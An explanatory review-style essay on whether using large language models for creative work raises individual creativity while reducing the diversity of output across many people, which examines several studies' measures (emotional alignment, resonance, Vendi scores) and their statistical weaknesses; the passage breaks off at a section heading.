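# AI-assisted creative work and the diversity of human perspectives

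## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to write new text on request. Since chatbots built on such models came into wide use at the end of 2022, people have used them to draft stories, think up products, plan research and polish essays. Researchers ask whether a person produces better stories or ideas with a model's help than without it. They also ask how the whole collection of stories and ideas changes when many people have the same help.

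The two answers seem to conflict. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with a model scored 0.27 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher on creativity than people who worked alone, but the diversity of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. By the usual conventions the gain is small and the loss is large, though the loss rests on only six comparisons from four studies, against 21 comparisons for creativity. The loss was still the steadier result. When the researchers left out one comparison at a time, it always remained distinguishable from zero, while the gain in creativity sometimes did not. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and they leave open whether the loss extends beyond GPT-4, then a leading model, and beyond tasks done in text.

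*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) calls this pattern a creativity-diversity paradox. The pattern is logically consistent. If every pupil in a class copies the best essay, the average essay improves, but the class has only one distinct essay. The dispute is over whether something similar has to happen when people work with a model.

In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) studied museum visitors who took turns with a chatbot to write stories. They argue that people keep their own emotional direction when they write this way, "potentially preserving the diversity of perspectives that makes collaboration valuable". When two AI agents (models that act as participants in their own right) did the same task, they influenced each other's emotional direction. The researchers suspect that this mutual influence is related to the sameness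 that others have found in groups.

The other answer starts from the model. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, describe users of the same model as drawing from one distribution of likely texts. Each draw tends to come from the densest part of the distribution, so the texts get better on average but become more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, add a feedback loop in which training favours common continuations, users adopt these in their own writing and thinking, and the common forms become even more common. On this account, a writer can feel fully in control and still produce work similar to everyone else's.

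### Novelty and collective diversity

Youngblood and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to people confusing novelty with collective diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before it. Collective diversity is how much the works in a set, made by different people or agents, differ from one another. If a hundred writers all use the same new plot, their stories are novel but hardly diverse, while a hundred retellings of different fairy tales are diverse but not novel. They cite a brainstorming experiment in which participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine participants who used ChatGPT each independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The name may well have been new for a toy, but the eight repeats added no diversity to the set of names.

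Novelty also depends on what one compares the work with. A contribution that is novel compared with the previous pages of the same story may be trite compared with every earlier book.

Homogenisation is a fall in collective diversity compared with what the same people would have made without the model. The same person can't write the same story for the first time twice, so researchers use a human-only baseline: comparable people who do the same task without AI. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had people write short stories or product pitches and gave half of them access to a chatbot. The chatbot's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, on measures that mix meaning and style, than the texts that the writers with access submitted. Compared with those drafts, the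 writers had restored a good deal of diversity. Compared with the work of people who wrote alone, which is the relevant baseline for homogenisation, their texts were still more alike on most of the same measures.

The size of any fall in diversity also depends on the adoption rate, which is the share of a population that uses the AI system for the task. An experiment that gives the model to everyone in the assisted group shows the extreme case. A population in which a third of the writers use it would lose less diversity, if it lost any.

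### Wording, ideas and perspectives

A set of texts can become less varied in one respect and not in another. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists ways essays can grow alike, from claims and themes to examples, narrative elements and phrasing. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish wording, ideas and perspectives. Wording is the choice and order of words. Ideas are what those words convey, such as the plot of a story, the claim of an essay or the comparison in a metaphor. A perspective is the outlook, experience or way of framing a problem that someone brings to the work, so it belongs to the person rather than the text. Sourati and colleagues discuss beliefs, values and interpretive frameworks, which grow out of culture, experience, ideology and identity, separately from language and styles of reasoning.

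Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, give a clear example of the same idea appearing in different wording. They ran transmission chains, experiments in which a work passes from one contributor to the next and changes at each step. Two all-AI chains started separately from the same prompt, and both arrived at a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The phrasing and the man's background differed.

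*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports an experiment in which 644 native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors for such things as the most boring class they had ever sat through. Each metaphor had a comparison ("It feels like...") and a reason ("This is because..."). Some participants worked without AI. Others received complete metaphors from a chatbot, which they could adopt, adapt or ignore. A third group had to think up the comparison themselves and received suggestions only for the reason. This third group's comparisons were about as varied as those of people without AI, with no detectable difference, while the group that received complete metaphors produced a narrower set. When comparison and reason were measured together, however, the third group's entries were also more alike. Dong and Yakura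 conclude that the ideas stayed diverse and only the expression moved toward a common style. That is a fair reading, but a chatbot that tells someone why a dull class resembles a stalled lift has supplied a little of the thought as well as the phrasing.

In the story-writing half of their work, Jo and Raghavan found that the chatbot's first drafts shared a lot of phrasing. Editing removed nearly all of the difference in wording between assisted and unassisted writers, but the assisted stories remained more alike on most of the broader measures. Jo and Raghavan infer that narrative structure and style had stayed similar even though the sentences varied.

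Neither experiment measured perspectives. A writer with an unusual view of grief may accept a stock plot because time is short, and still hold that view even though no reader could find it in the finished story. Writing with AI can also change what a person thinks. Sourati and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with a model slanted toward a positive or a negative framing of social media. Afterwards, the participants' own survey answers had shifted in the direction of the slant. This evidence comes from questioning people, whereas most research on diversity examines only texts. Even in texts, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), researchers have mostly measured the diversity of words or ideas and have neglected the structure of essays, such as the depth of the argument.

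Dong and Yakura use separate terms for the diversity of a group of contributors and the diversity of the works they produce. A diverse group normally produces diverse works because people who see a problem differently tend to search for answers in different places. AI assistance could prevent this even if the contributors remain as different from one another as before.

### How to put a number on diversity

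The simplest method is to sort works into kinds and count. Suppose that ten people each write a story and a reader groups the stories by plot. The Gini-Simpson index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₖ²)

Here k is the number of plots and each p is the share of stories with a given plot. If all ten stories have different plots, each share is 0.1, each square is 0.01, and the ten squares add up to 0.1, so the index is 0.9. If six stories share a plot and the other four each have a plot of their own, the sum is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, and the index is 0.6.

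The result is the chance that two stories drawn at random have different plots, if the first is returned to the set before the second is drawn. Ten stories with ten different plots score 0.9 rather than 1 because the second draw picks the same story again one time in ten. The maximum score rises with the size of the set (twenty different plots would score 0.95), so the index compares sets fairly only when they are the same size.

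To count plots, someone has to classify any two as either the same or different. Most studies avoid this by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text's meaning. A program trained on a large body of text computes these lists, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. One minus the similarity is used as the distance between the texts.

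Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between every pair of works in the set. Three stories form three pairs, and if their distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6. Li and colleagues use a measure of this kind and compare each story only with others that answer the same prompt, since stories about different subjects would differ anyway. Dong and Yakura instead measure how close each metaphor lies to the average position of all the others on its topic. The set is less diverse when its metaphors lie closer to those averages.

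Counting and measuring distance are related ways to assess diversity. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) defines collective diversity as the average dissimilarity of two works drawn at random from the set. If similarity can only be one for "same" or zero for "different", this formula becomes the Gini-Simpson index, which is based on counts. With embeddings, similarity can also take any value in between. But embeddings capture style as well as meaning, so ten paraphrases of one plot will show some diversity, while a count of plots would show none.

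### Creative autonomy and coupling

Creative autonomy means that a person keeps control of the direction of the work instead of following the model. Control is hard to observe, so researchers use four rather different proxies for it.

Fundal and colleagues measure emotional alignment, the correlation between the emotional tone of one partner's turn and that of the other's adjacent turn. A visitor counts as autonomous if their sentences do not become more positive when the chatbot's do. Dong and Yakura look at who supplies the ideas, and their third group qualifies because its members thought up their own comparisons. Another possible criterion is who makes the last edit. Nguyen and colleagues include an arrangement in which the AI produces the ideas and the draft and a person finalises the text. Jo and Raghavan use a finer measure of what remains after such editing, calculating how much of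 a finished story consists of word sequences that first appeared in the chatbot's replies. A person can also steer by selecting among outputs. Youngblood and colleagues mention teams in the AI Song Contest, a competition for music made with AI, that had models generate large amounts of material and then chose what to keep.

A person can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. For example, someone who picks the best of fifty machine-made melodies makes every choice without composing any of the music. A writer working with a cheerful chatbot can stay gloomy while adopting every plot turn it suggests.

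The differences affect results. In the metaphor experiment, the metaphors became less diverse as a set when the chatbot supplied the ideas. Nguyen and colleagues also had an AI agent supply ideas, but people then wrote the answers themselves. Their answers were more diverse than those of people working alone when the task was to propose scientific hypotheses, and slightly less diverse when it was to write very short stories. These participants had given up their autonomy if autonomy depends on who has the ideas, but had kept it if autonomy depends on who makes the last edit. The tasks may explain part of the discrepancy between the two studies. A metaphor is so short that accepting the idea is nearly the same as accepting the finished work, whereas the participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues still had to write an answer.

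Coupling means that one partner's next contribution depends on the other's last one. It is one-directional if, for example, the chatbot's turns depend on the person's but the person's do not depend on the chatbot's. It is bidirectional if each depends on the other. In the museum, the chatbot's tone followed the visitors', but the visitors' tone did not measurably follow the chatbot's, whereas two models followed each other's tone. A correlation between adjacent turns is evidence of coupling but does not prove it, because two partners writing about a funeral would both turn sombre even if neither read the other's sentences.

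The argument from autonomy needs to explain how coupling, a property of a single collaboration, affects collective diversity, a property of many. Two copies of one model have no outside source of direction, so they might settle on whatever that model makes most probable. When a person leads and the model follows, the person decides where the story goes. A set of such stories will be diverse provided that people want to write different stories and that they lead in plot or theme as well as in tone. A model that follows each person's mood can still offer everyone the same twist, and if most people accept it, their stories will share a plot however much the moods differ.

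## A field study of storytelling with a model, turn by turn

The stories behind the argument from autonomy come from a nine-day event at the Science Museums of Aarhus University in Denmark. Fundal and colleagues set up three stations, each with a screen laid out like an open book. A visitor or group typed the next piece of a story in Danish, and GPT-4o continued it in at most 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They took turns for as long as the visitor liked. The next visitor picked up the same story, and each station began a new one every morning.

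The event produced 27 stories and 3,230 interactions, each with one turn by a visitor and one by the model. The abstract gives the number of visitors as more than 3,000, but that figure matches the number of interactions. The system recorded 768 participant IDs, some of which stood for groups. On average, a story ran for about 120 interactions, and about 28 people or groups wrote its human half, taking about four turns each. A smaller model then corrected the visitors' spelling and grammar, and the researchers dropped 54 interactions that were corrected so heavily that the original was probably nonsense.

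To find out which patterns depended on people, the researchers generated a second set of 27 stories with another model in the visitor's role. Every real session had a simulated counterpart of the same length. The storytelling model always had the whole story as context, but the simulated visitor started each session with only the last interaction, much as a person walking up to the screen would know little of the story so far.

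### Who followed whose tone

Fundal and colleagues scored the emotional tone of every turn on a scale from negative to positive, using its similarity to lists of emotion words and a Danish sentiment dictionary. For each direction, they calculated the emotional alignment in every story and tested whether the average of the 27 correlations differed from zero. The t values below are that average divided by its standard error, so a value above about 2 or below about -2 would rarely arise by chance.

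| Who responds | Visitors and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| The model, to the visitor (real or simulated) | t = 4.22 | t = 9.03 |
| The visitor (real or simulated), to the model | t = -0.09 | t = 3.68 |

Only the visitors showed no reliable following (p = .93).

Even in the simulation, where no human was involved, the visitor followed its partner less than its partner followed it. When the researchers analysed all four sets of correlations together, they found weaker alignment in the museum than in the simulation, and weaker alignment by the visitor than by the visitor's partner. The gap between the two roles was not significantly larger when a person played the visitor (p = .33). Some of the asymmetry in the table may therefore come from the visitor's role rather than from a difference between people and machines, perhaps because the simulated visitor had less of the story to go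 on.

The finding that visitors did not follow the model's mood is also imprecise. Fundal and colleagues give no margin of error, but we can estimate one. With 120 interactions per story, chance alone would make each story's correlation vary by about 0.09, and the average of 27 stories by about 0.02. On those assumptions, the true average probably lies within 0.04 of zero. The real margin must be wider, since stories differ from one another and neighbouring turns are not independent. Strong following looks unlikely, but weak following remains possible, and a claim of independence would need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Noisy scores can't be the whole explanation, because the same scores were good enough to detect the model following the visitors. The average could also be near zero because some visitors matched the model's mood while others deliberately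 wrote against it. In addition, nearly a quarter of the visitors' turns came from newcomers, who had less reason to care about the mood of the page.

A correlation also doesn't measure overall tone. A model can follow every rise and fall in a visitor's mood and still make each story a little more positive than the visitor would have. On average, the model's turns were more positive than the visitors' by 0.072 on the study's scale.

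The researchers also divided each session into early, middle and late stages and compared the gap in tone between visitor and model across them. When the gap widened from the early to the middle stage, it tended to narrow afterwards, and vice versa. They call this the rubber-band effect and suggest that constraints in the model pull the collaboration back. The slope relating the second change to the first was -0.68 in the museum and -0.45 in the simulation. However, the middle-stage gap is part of both changes, added in the first and subtracted in the second. If the three gaps were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the expected slope would be -0.5. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrate the same problem in research on brain stimulation. They drew 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers and found a correlation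 of -0.67 between the first number in each pair and the change from first to second. Sessions had about four interactions, so a stage often held only one or two, and chance fluctuation could produce most of the rubber-band effect.

### How far the stories wandered

The second measure, semantic exploration, is how widely the visitors' turns ranged in meaning. Fundal and colleagues split the visitor's turns in a story, in order, into blocks of, say, three. They averaged the embeddings within each block, measured the distances between the block averages, and repeated this with larger and larger blocks. If a writer stays on one subject, the small differences cancel out and the averages quickly converge as the blocks grow. If the story moves from a medieval castle to a spaceship, the averages stay apart even when the blocks are large.

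As block size increased, the distances shrank more slowly for human visitors than for simulated ones, which means the human visitors' contributions were more varied. The slope of the logarithm of distance on block size was -0.198 for the human visitors and -0.245 for the simulated ones, a difference well beyond chance.

But the comparison sets 768 people and groups against one model. Every few turns someone new with different interests came to the museum's screen, whereas the newcomer in the simulation was the same model with a shorter context. Fundal and colleagues mention this explanation when they report the result but reject it in their discussion, arguing that the pattern also occurs within individual participants' sequences and so probably reflects a cognitive difference between people and models. No analysis in their paper supports that argument. The statistical model used to estimate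 the two slopes groups the turns by story and has no term for the participant, and the four interactions in a session are very few to divide into blocks. Their only analysis of individual participants showed the rubber-band effect, which concerns tone.

Even if the reply were right, the measure describes variety within a story and can't show whether collective diversity rose or fell.

### Novelty, transience and resonance

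The third set of measures is meant to show whose ideas shape the story. It comes from Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, who analysed more than 40,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. They described each speech as a mixture of topics and calculated how surprising that mixture would be to someone who knew only another speech. A speech's novelty is its average surprise given the speeches before it. Its transience is its average surprise given the speeches after it. The difference is its resonance:

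resonance = novelty - transience

Suppose a deputy interrupts a debate on taxes to complain about the noise, and the others go back to taxes. The interruption is equally surprising relative to the speeches before and after it, so its resonance is about zero. If the others start discussing the noise instead, the interruption is still surprising relative to the earlier speeches but not the later ones, so its resonance is high.

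Most speeches in the parliament were about as transient as they were novel, so what was new was usually soon forgotten. Still, resonance rose with novelty, which Barron and colleagues call an innovation bias. This is informative because a speech on a strange subject will normally be surprising compared with both the speeches before it and those after it. If a debate had no tendency to adopt new things, novelty and transience would be equal on average, and a plot of resonance against novelty would be flat.

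In the museum study, Fundal and colleagues used a language model, Mistral 7B, to measure surprise. Novelty became the average surprise of the words in a turn, in bits per token, given the 128 tokens before it, and transience became the average surprise of the 128 tokens after the turn, given the turn. Transience now describes a different piece of text from novelty, so there is no longer any reason to expect the two to be equal.

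The consequence follows from the definition of a regression slope:

slope of resonance on novelty
= Cov(novelty - transience, novelty) / Var(novelty)
= 1 - Cov(transience, novelty) / Var(novelty)
= 1 - slope of transience on novelty

If transience is unrelated to novelty, the slope of resonance on novelty is exactly 1. For example, two visitors' turns might have novelties of 4 and 8 bits. The model ignores both and describes a forest in plain prose, which has a surprise of 4 bits each time. Subtracting that from the novelties gives resonances of 0 and 4 bits, so resonance rises one for one with novelty even though neither visitor's idea survived.

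Fundal and colleagues report slopes of 0.973 for the visitors and 0.842 for the model. They conclude that surprising turns tend to stick, and that this holds more strongly for people. The slopes imply that each additional bit of surprise made the following text about 0.027 bits harder to predict after a visitor's turn and about 0.158 bits harder after the model's. These figures are approximate because the regression also accounts for the length of the turns. On these figures, the text after a visitor's unusual turn was almost as predictable as after an ordinary one, but the slope can't show whether the model worked the idea smoothly into the story or carried on as before.

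Fundal and colleagues also found that the visitors' turns had higher transience than the model's. They use this to answer the suspicion that visitors appear influential only because the model's job is to continue whatever they write. If that were so, they argue, the model's turns would have had the higher transience. The result does count against that suspicion, but it also counts against the claim that the visitors' ideas lasted longer, because by the paper's own definition a turn with high transience is less predictive of what comes next and persists less.

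The visitors' turns were clearly more novel than the model's, but the kind of novelty is in doubt. One language model can usually predict another's prose easily, and a clumsy sentence can be as hard for it to predict as an original idea.

### From an unmatched tone to a valuable collaboration

Fundal and colleagues draw their conclusion about diversity from the emotional alignment. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

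1. The visitors' tone did not follow the model's.
2. The visitors therefore kept control of the emotional direction of their writing.
3. Because they kept it, the diversity of perspectives survived.
4. That diversity is what makes collaboration valuable.

The researchers also draw a contrast with the two models, whose tighter coupling "may reflect" the homogenisation found in groups. They use the word "potentially" when they extend the argument to diversity, and say that they avoid strong claims about inherent differences between people and models. They are proposing a hypothesis, and their data test only its first step.

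A lack of correlation between a visitor's tone and the model's does not show that the visitor controlled the story, since a visitor who ignored the screen and typed a joke about a friend would also show no correlation. Control also requires some effect on where the story goes, and the museum data support this part of the argument because the model's tone followed the visitors'. The data can't show whether the visitors' independence had anything to do with writing alongside a machine. People who take turns with a stranger may ignore the stranger's mood just as much. Fundal and colleagues acknowledge that they need a condition in which people write with other people, which they could not arrange in the museum.

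The inference from tone to perspectives is the weakest, because a score that runs from negative to positive misses most of what a perspective contains. Two visitors may describe the same battle in equally bleak language, though one blames the king and the other the rebels. Two people who see the world in the same way may also write scenes that differ in tone, one cheerful and one sad.

"Diversity of perspectives" could mean the difference between the two partners in one collaboration, or the differences among all the people who collaborate with models. The evidence fits the narrower reading better, since a visitor who doesn't drift toward the model's tone is still contributing something the model would not have. Fundal and colleagues seem to have this reading in mind when they connect their result to a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together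 rarely outperform the better of the two alone, but have an advantage in open-ended creative work. Emotional autonomy might be one reason for that advantage. But nobody rated the museum stories, so the study doesn't show that the more independent visitors produced better ones.

The wider reading is the one that matters for homogenisation, and the contrast with pairs of models depends on it. But the two studies cited for that contrast, by Anderson and colleagues and by Doshi and Hauser (both 2024), studied people who had help from AI, as Fundal and colleagues say in their introduction. Those people's output still became more alike. If they also kept their own emotional direction, then autonomy of that kind is not enough to preserve collective diversity. If they did not, the museum result may be specific to that setting. The simulation of two models can't settle this, since correlated tones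 do not prove coupling.

### Two later studies, one with human pairs

*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) has since narrowed two of the gaps in the museum study. It moved the task into controlled sessions, where each participant wrote one story in English with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5, in ten interactions with turns of 25 to 30 words. The analysis covers 87 stories.

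This time people did follow the model. The average correlation between the model's tone and the tone of the person's next turn was 0.091, small but distinguishable from zero (t = 2.14, p = .035). The correlation between the person's tone and the model's next turn was 0.232, and the difference between the two was also reliable. Fundal and Bizzoni still credit people with more emotional autonomy than the models, but now as a difference of degree. The museum study may have missed a weak effect. Or the setting may have changed people's behaviour, since someone who writes a whole story alone with a partner has more reason to read the partner's sentences closely than a visitor who stays for four turns.

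The same study contains better evidence that individuals stick with their own ideas. A person's turn resembled that person's previous turn slightly more than it resembled the model's turn in between. The difference was only 0.012 in cosine similarity, and some of it may be personal style, but each comparison is within one writer, which is the kind of evidence the claim about individual museum visitors needed. The models' turns were not reliably more similar to their own previous turns than to the person's turn in between.

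Fundal and Bizzoni also report the slopes of resonance and transience on novelty, and point out that the two are algebraically linked. The slopes were 0.941 and 0.059 for people, and 0.837 and 0.164 for the models. Each pair adds up to one, apart from rounding.

*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) added the missing condition, in which two people write together. Seventy-two students, paired anonymously, wrote 36 stories under the same instructions. The researchers compared these with 97 stories by a person and a model and 80 by two copies of the same model. Partners tended to follow each other's tone in all three conditions. In the mixed pairs the model followed more than the person did, but this imbalance was not reliably greater than in the other pairs (p = .106). The researchers treat adapting to a partner's tone as a general feature of writing together.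 They do not report whether people followed a human partner more closely than they followed a model, which is the most important comparison for the argument from autonomy.

Their new measure of influence comes closer to persistence than the museum's did. It measures how much better one can predict the next turn from the current turn and the earlier story than from the earlier story alone. The table gives this uptake as a percentage reduction in surprise.

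| Whose turn it was | Uptake when a person wrote next | Uptake when a model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| A person's | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| A model's | 12.0% | 38.4% |

In the mixed pairs, models took up much more from people (30.0%) than people took up from models (12.0%). The rest of the table suggests that this is mostly because models build more than people do on whatever comes before, rather than because people led the stories. Models built heavily on people's turns and even more on other models' turns. People took up somewhat less from a model than from another person, so they may also be slightly more reserved toward machines.

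The study also sets a stricter standard for an innovation bias. The slope of resonance on novelty now has to exceed 1, meaning that more surprising turns help more in predicting the next one. The slope was 1.217 in the mixed pairs, 1.066 between people and 0.956 between models. The museum's slopes of 0.973 and 0.842 would not meet this standard, although the measures differ too much for a close comparison. The high slope for mixed pairs should also be read with some care, because it pools both partners' turns. People's turns were more novel on average, and they were also the ones that a model answered. A line through just the two partners' averages has a slope of about 1.5, so the difference between the roles is enough to steepen the pooled slope, even if novelty makes no special difference within either role.

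The later study removes much of the doubt about the museum result on novelty. Fundal and colleagues recalculated the mixed pairs' scores after replacing the real beginning of each story with text from an unrelated one. Most of the predictability disappeared, so the measure was picking up the story's content and not just a familiar style. After they subtracted the predictability that remained, people's turns were still harder to predict from the story than the models' turns, so people do seem to add more that the story so far did not suggest. Adjacent turns also differed more in meaning in the mixed pairs (0.316) than between two models (0.296) or two people (0.287). This supports the narrower reading of "diversity of perspectives", in which a person and a model remain different from each other while they write.

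One comparison of the published averages may count against the wider reading. Turns by two people writing together had an average tone of -0.187, and turns by two models averaged +0.116. In Fundal and Bizzoni's study, people who wrote with a model averaged -0.089, a more positive tone than that of people who wrote with each other. The difference may mean nothing, because the participants were different and neither paper tests the comparison. But it is what we would expect if writing with a model made everyone's tone slightly more positive, an effect the turn-by-turn correlations would miss.

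All the stories in the three-way comparison answer the same open instruction, and the researchers have made them public, so one could measure how much the 97 mixed stories differ from one another and compare that with the variation among the 36 stories by human pairs. The comparison would need to allow for each of those 36 stories having two human authors. The published analyses compare turns and partners within a story but do not compare stories with one another.

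## Experiments with groups of AI agents, alone and mixed with people

In the museum simulation, two models followed each other's tone, and the argument from autonomy links such mutual influence to sameness. But two copies of one model would also write alike if neither read the other's text. To tell how much of the similarity comes from interaction, we need to know how alike the agents would have been without it.

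### Coupling or a shared source

Suppose a hundred groups of three agents each write a research proposal, and the hundred proposals are much alike. The agents in each group may have talked one another out of their stranger ideas, which would be an effect of coupling. Or all 300 agents may be copies of a model that produces few strange ideas, in which case they share a source and would have written much the same proposals in isolation.

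To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs agents with the same model, instructions and number of attempts as those in the groups, but who work without seeing any other agent's proposals. If their proposals are as alike as those of the groups, interaction did not make the groups' proposals more alike. Psychologists who study brainstorming make this comparison with nominal groups, formed by pooling the ideas of people who worked alone.

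Shuffled pairs serve a similar purpose for finished conversations. The researcher pairs one agent's turns from one conversation with the other agent's turns from a different conversation, then recalculates the correlation. If a model's stories usually start calmly, grow tense and end happily, the two agents' tones will be correlated even in a shuffled pair. Only the part of the correlation that disappears with shuffling is evidence that the agents reacted to each other.

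Agents can influence one another strongly without reducing collective diversity. Suppose that proposals from agents working alone vary in ambition, with variance σ². If agents meet in groups of three and each group settles on the average of its members' starting ideas, the variance across groups is only σ²/3, so the proposals have become more alike. If each group instead adopts the idea of one randomly chosen member, the variance across groups stays at σ², even though the members of each group agree completely. Agreement within groups therefore doesn't show whether the groups have become more like one another.

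### Models that never met

Coupling cannot explain the similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), because the models did not interact. More than 70 models each answered 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people make to chatbots, 50 times per request. Among the 25 models analysed in detail, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

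These figures are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. They note that this range is only a reference for the scale, since answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) sought a fairer comparison, using answers from 43 of the models. It compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The answers from the least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as similar as answers with different ideas typically are.

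Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded that level when one model answered the same request repeatedly, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Instead of using embeddings, they had another model label what each answer compared time to, and 80.5% included a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

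*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on standard tests of verbal creativity, such as thinking up unusual uses for an everyday object (the Alternative Uses Task). The models' answers differed less from one another than the people's did. Wenger told the psychology news site PsyPost that companies train most models on roughly the same huge collections of internet text. If she is right, agents can share much of their training data even when they run on models from different companies.

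Asking a model for originality only partly helps. Schaeffer and colleagues' most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that they couldn't classify. The effective number of ideas did not reliably rise. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompting could make individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

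### Ten thousand research proposals

Models can produce similar work without interacting, but Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that interaction makes their work even more similar. They had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. In a typical session, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, then one of them wrote a proposal. Each type of group held 50 separate sessions per topic. The researchers attribute the differences in diversity to structural coupling, meaning that interaction narrows the range of ideas the agents explore. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes mainly from how agents interact, not from a weakness of the model.

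Their main measure, the Vendi score, turns the similarities within a set into an effective number of distinct works. To calculate it for n works, one writes the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that describe how the variation in the set is spread over independent directions. Here they are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares. The score is

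V = exp(-(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + ... + λₙ ln λₙ))

where each λ is an eigenvalue, and an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing. If similarity can only be one or zero, the eigenvalues above zero are simply the shares of each kind of work. Ten stories with ten different plots then score 10, and ten stories with the same plot score 1. If six stories share a plot and the other four each have their own, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and four times 0.1. The score is about 3.4, lower than the five plots in the set because one plot dominates.

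With embeddings, the Vendi score is no longer a count of ideas. Fifty proposals with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score about 5.8, even if a reader thought all fifty were different. The score still ranks sets sensibly. When Chen and colleagues asked five PhD students which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the majority agreed with the score in 87% of comparisons.

The table gives the results for five types of group. The roles existed only in the prompts, since every agent was the same model. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the quality of 60 sampled proposals from each type of group.

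| Roles in the group | Vendi score | Overall quality (out of 10) | Workability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers with no distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

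Chen and colleagues see this as a drawback of authority. The junior groups' proposals were 74% more diverse than those of the interdisciplinary experts but scored 0.62 points lower on quality. The judge also found them easier to carry out.

A simpler explanation for the experts' low score is how they were prompted. The three experts always came from AI, biology and medicine, whatever the topic, and the one who wrote the proposal was told to fuse principles from biology and medicine into a new method, even when the topic was robotics or fairness. The scores in the table pool the proposals on all 20 topics, so this instruction makes the experts' whole set more alike. When Chen and colleagues calculated the score separately for each topic, the junior groups averaged 2.76 and the experts 2.20, which reduced the junior groups' lead from 74% to 25%.

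The two types of group also had the same structure, with three agents talking without a leader and one of them writing up the result. A difference between the groups therefore can't show that hierarchy reduces diversity. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared flat groups that differed only in whether the prompts gave agents senior or junior roles. The senior agents scored slightly higher, at 3.02 per topic against 2.89 for the junior agents.

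A better test of hierarchy is to compare groups that have a leader with leaderless groups of senior researchers. In the pooled scores, the groups with a leader were more diverse. Within topics, they averaged 2.29, but the appendices are inconsistent about the leaderless groups. One gives 3.09, which would mean that a leader reduces diversity, while the differences in another imply 1.66, which would mean that a leader increases it.

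There is good evidence that agents followed their leaders. In groups with a leader, later turns had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening turn, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening turn in the junior groups. This is partly because the collaborators had instructions to follow the leader's assignments. Groups that follow their leaders can still produce different ideas from one another, as in the example where each group adopts one member's idea.

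### Larger groups and the missing control

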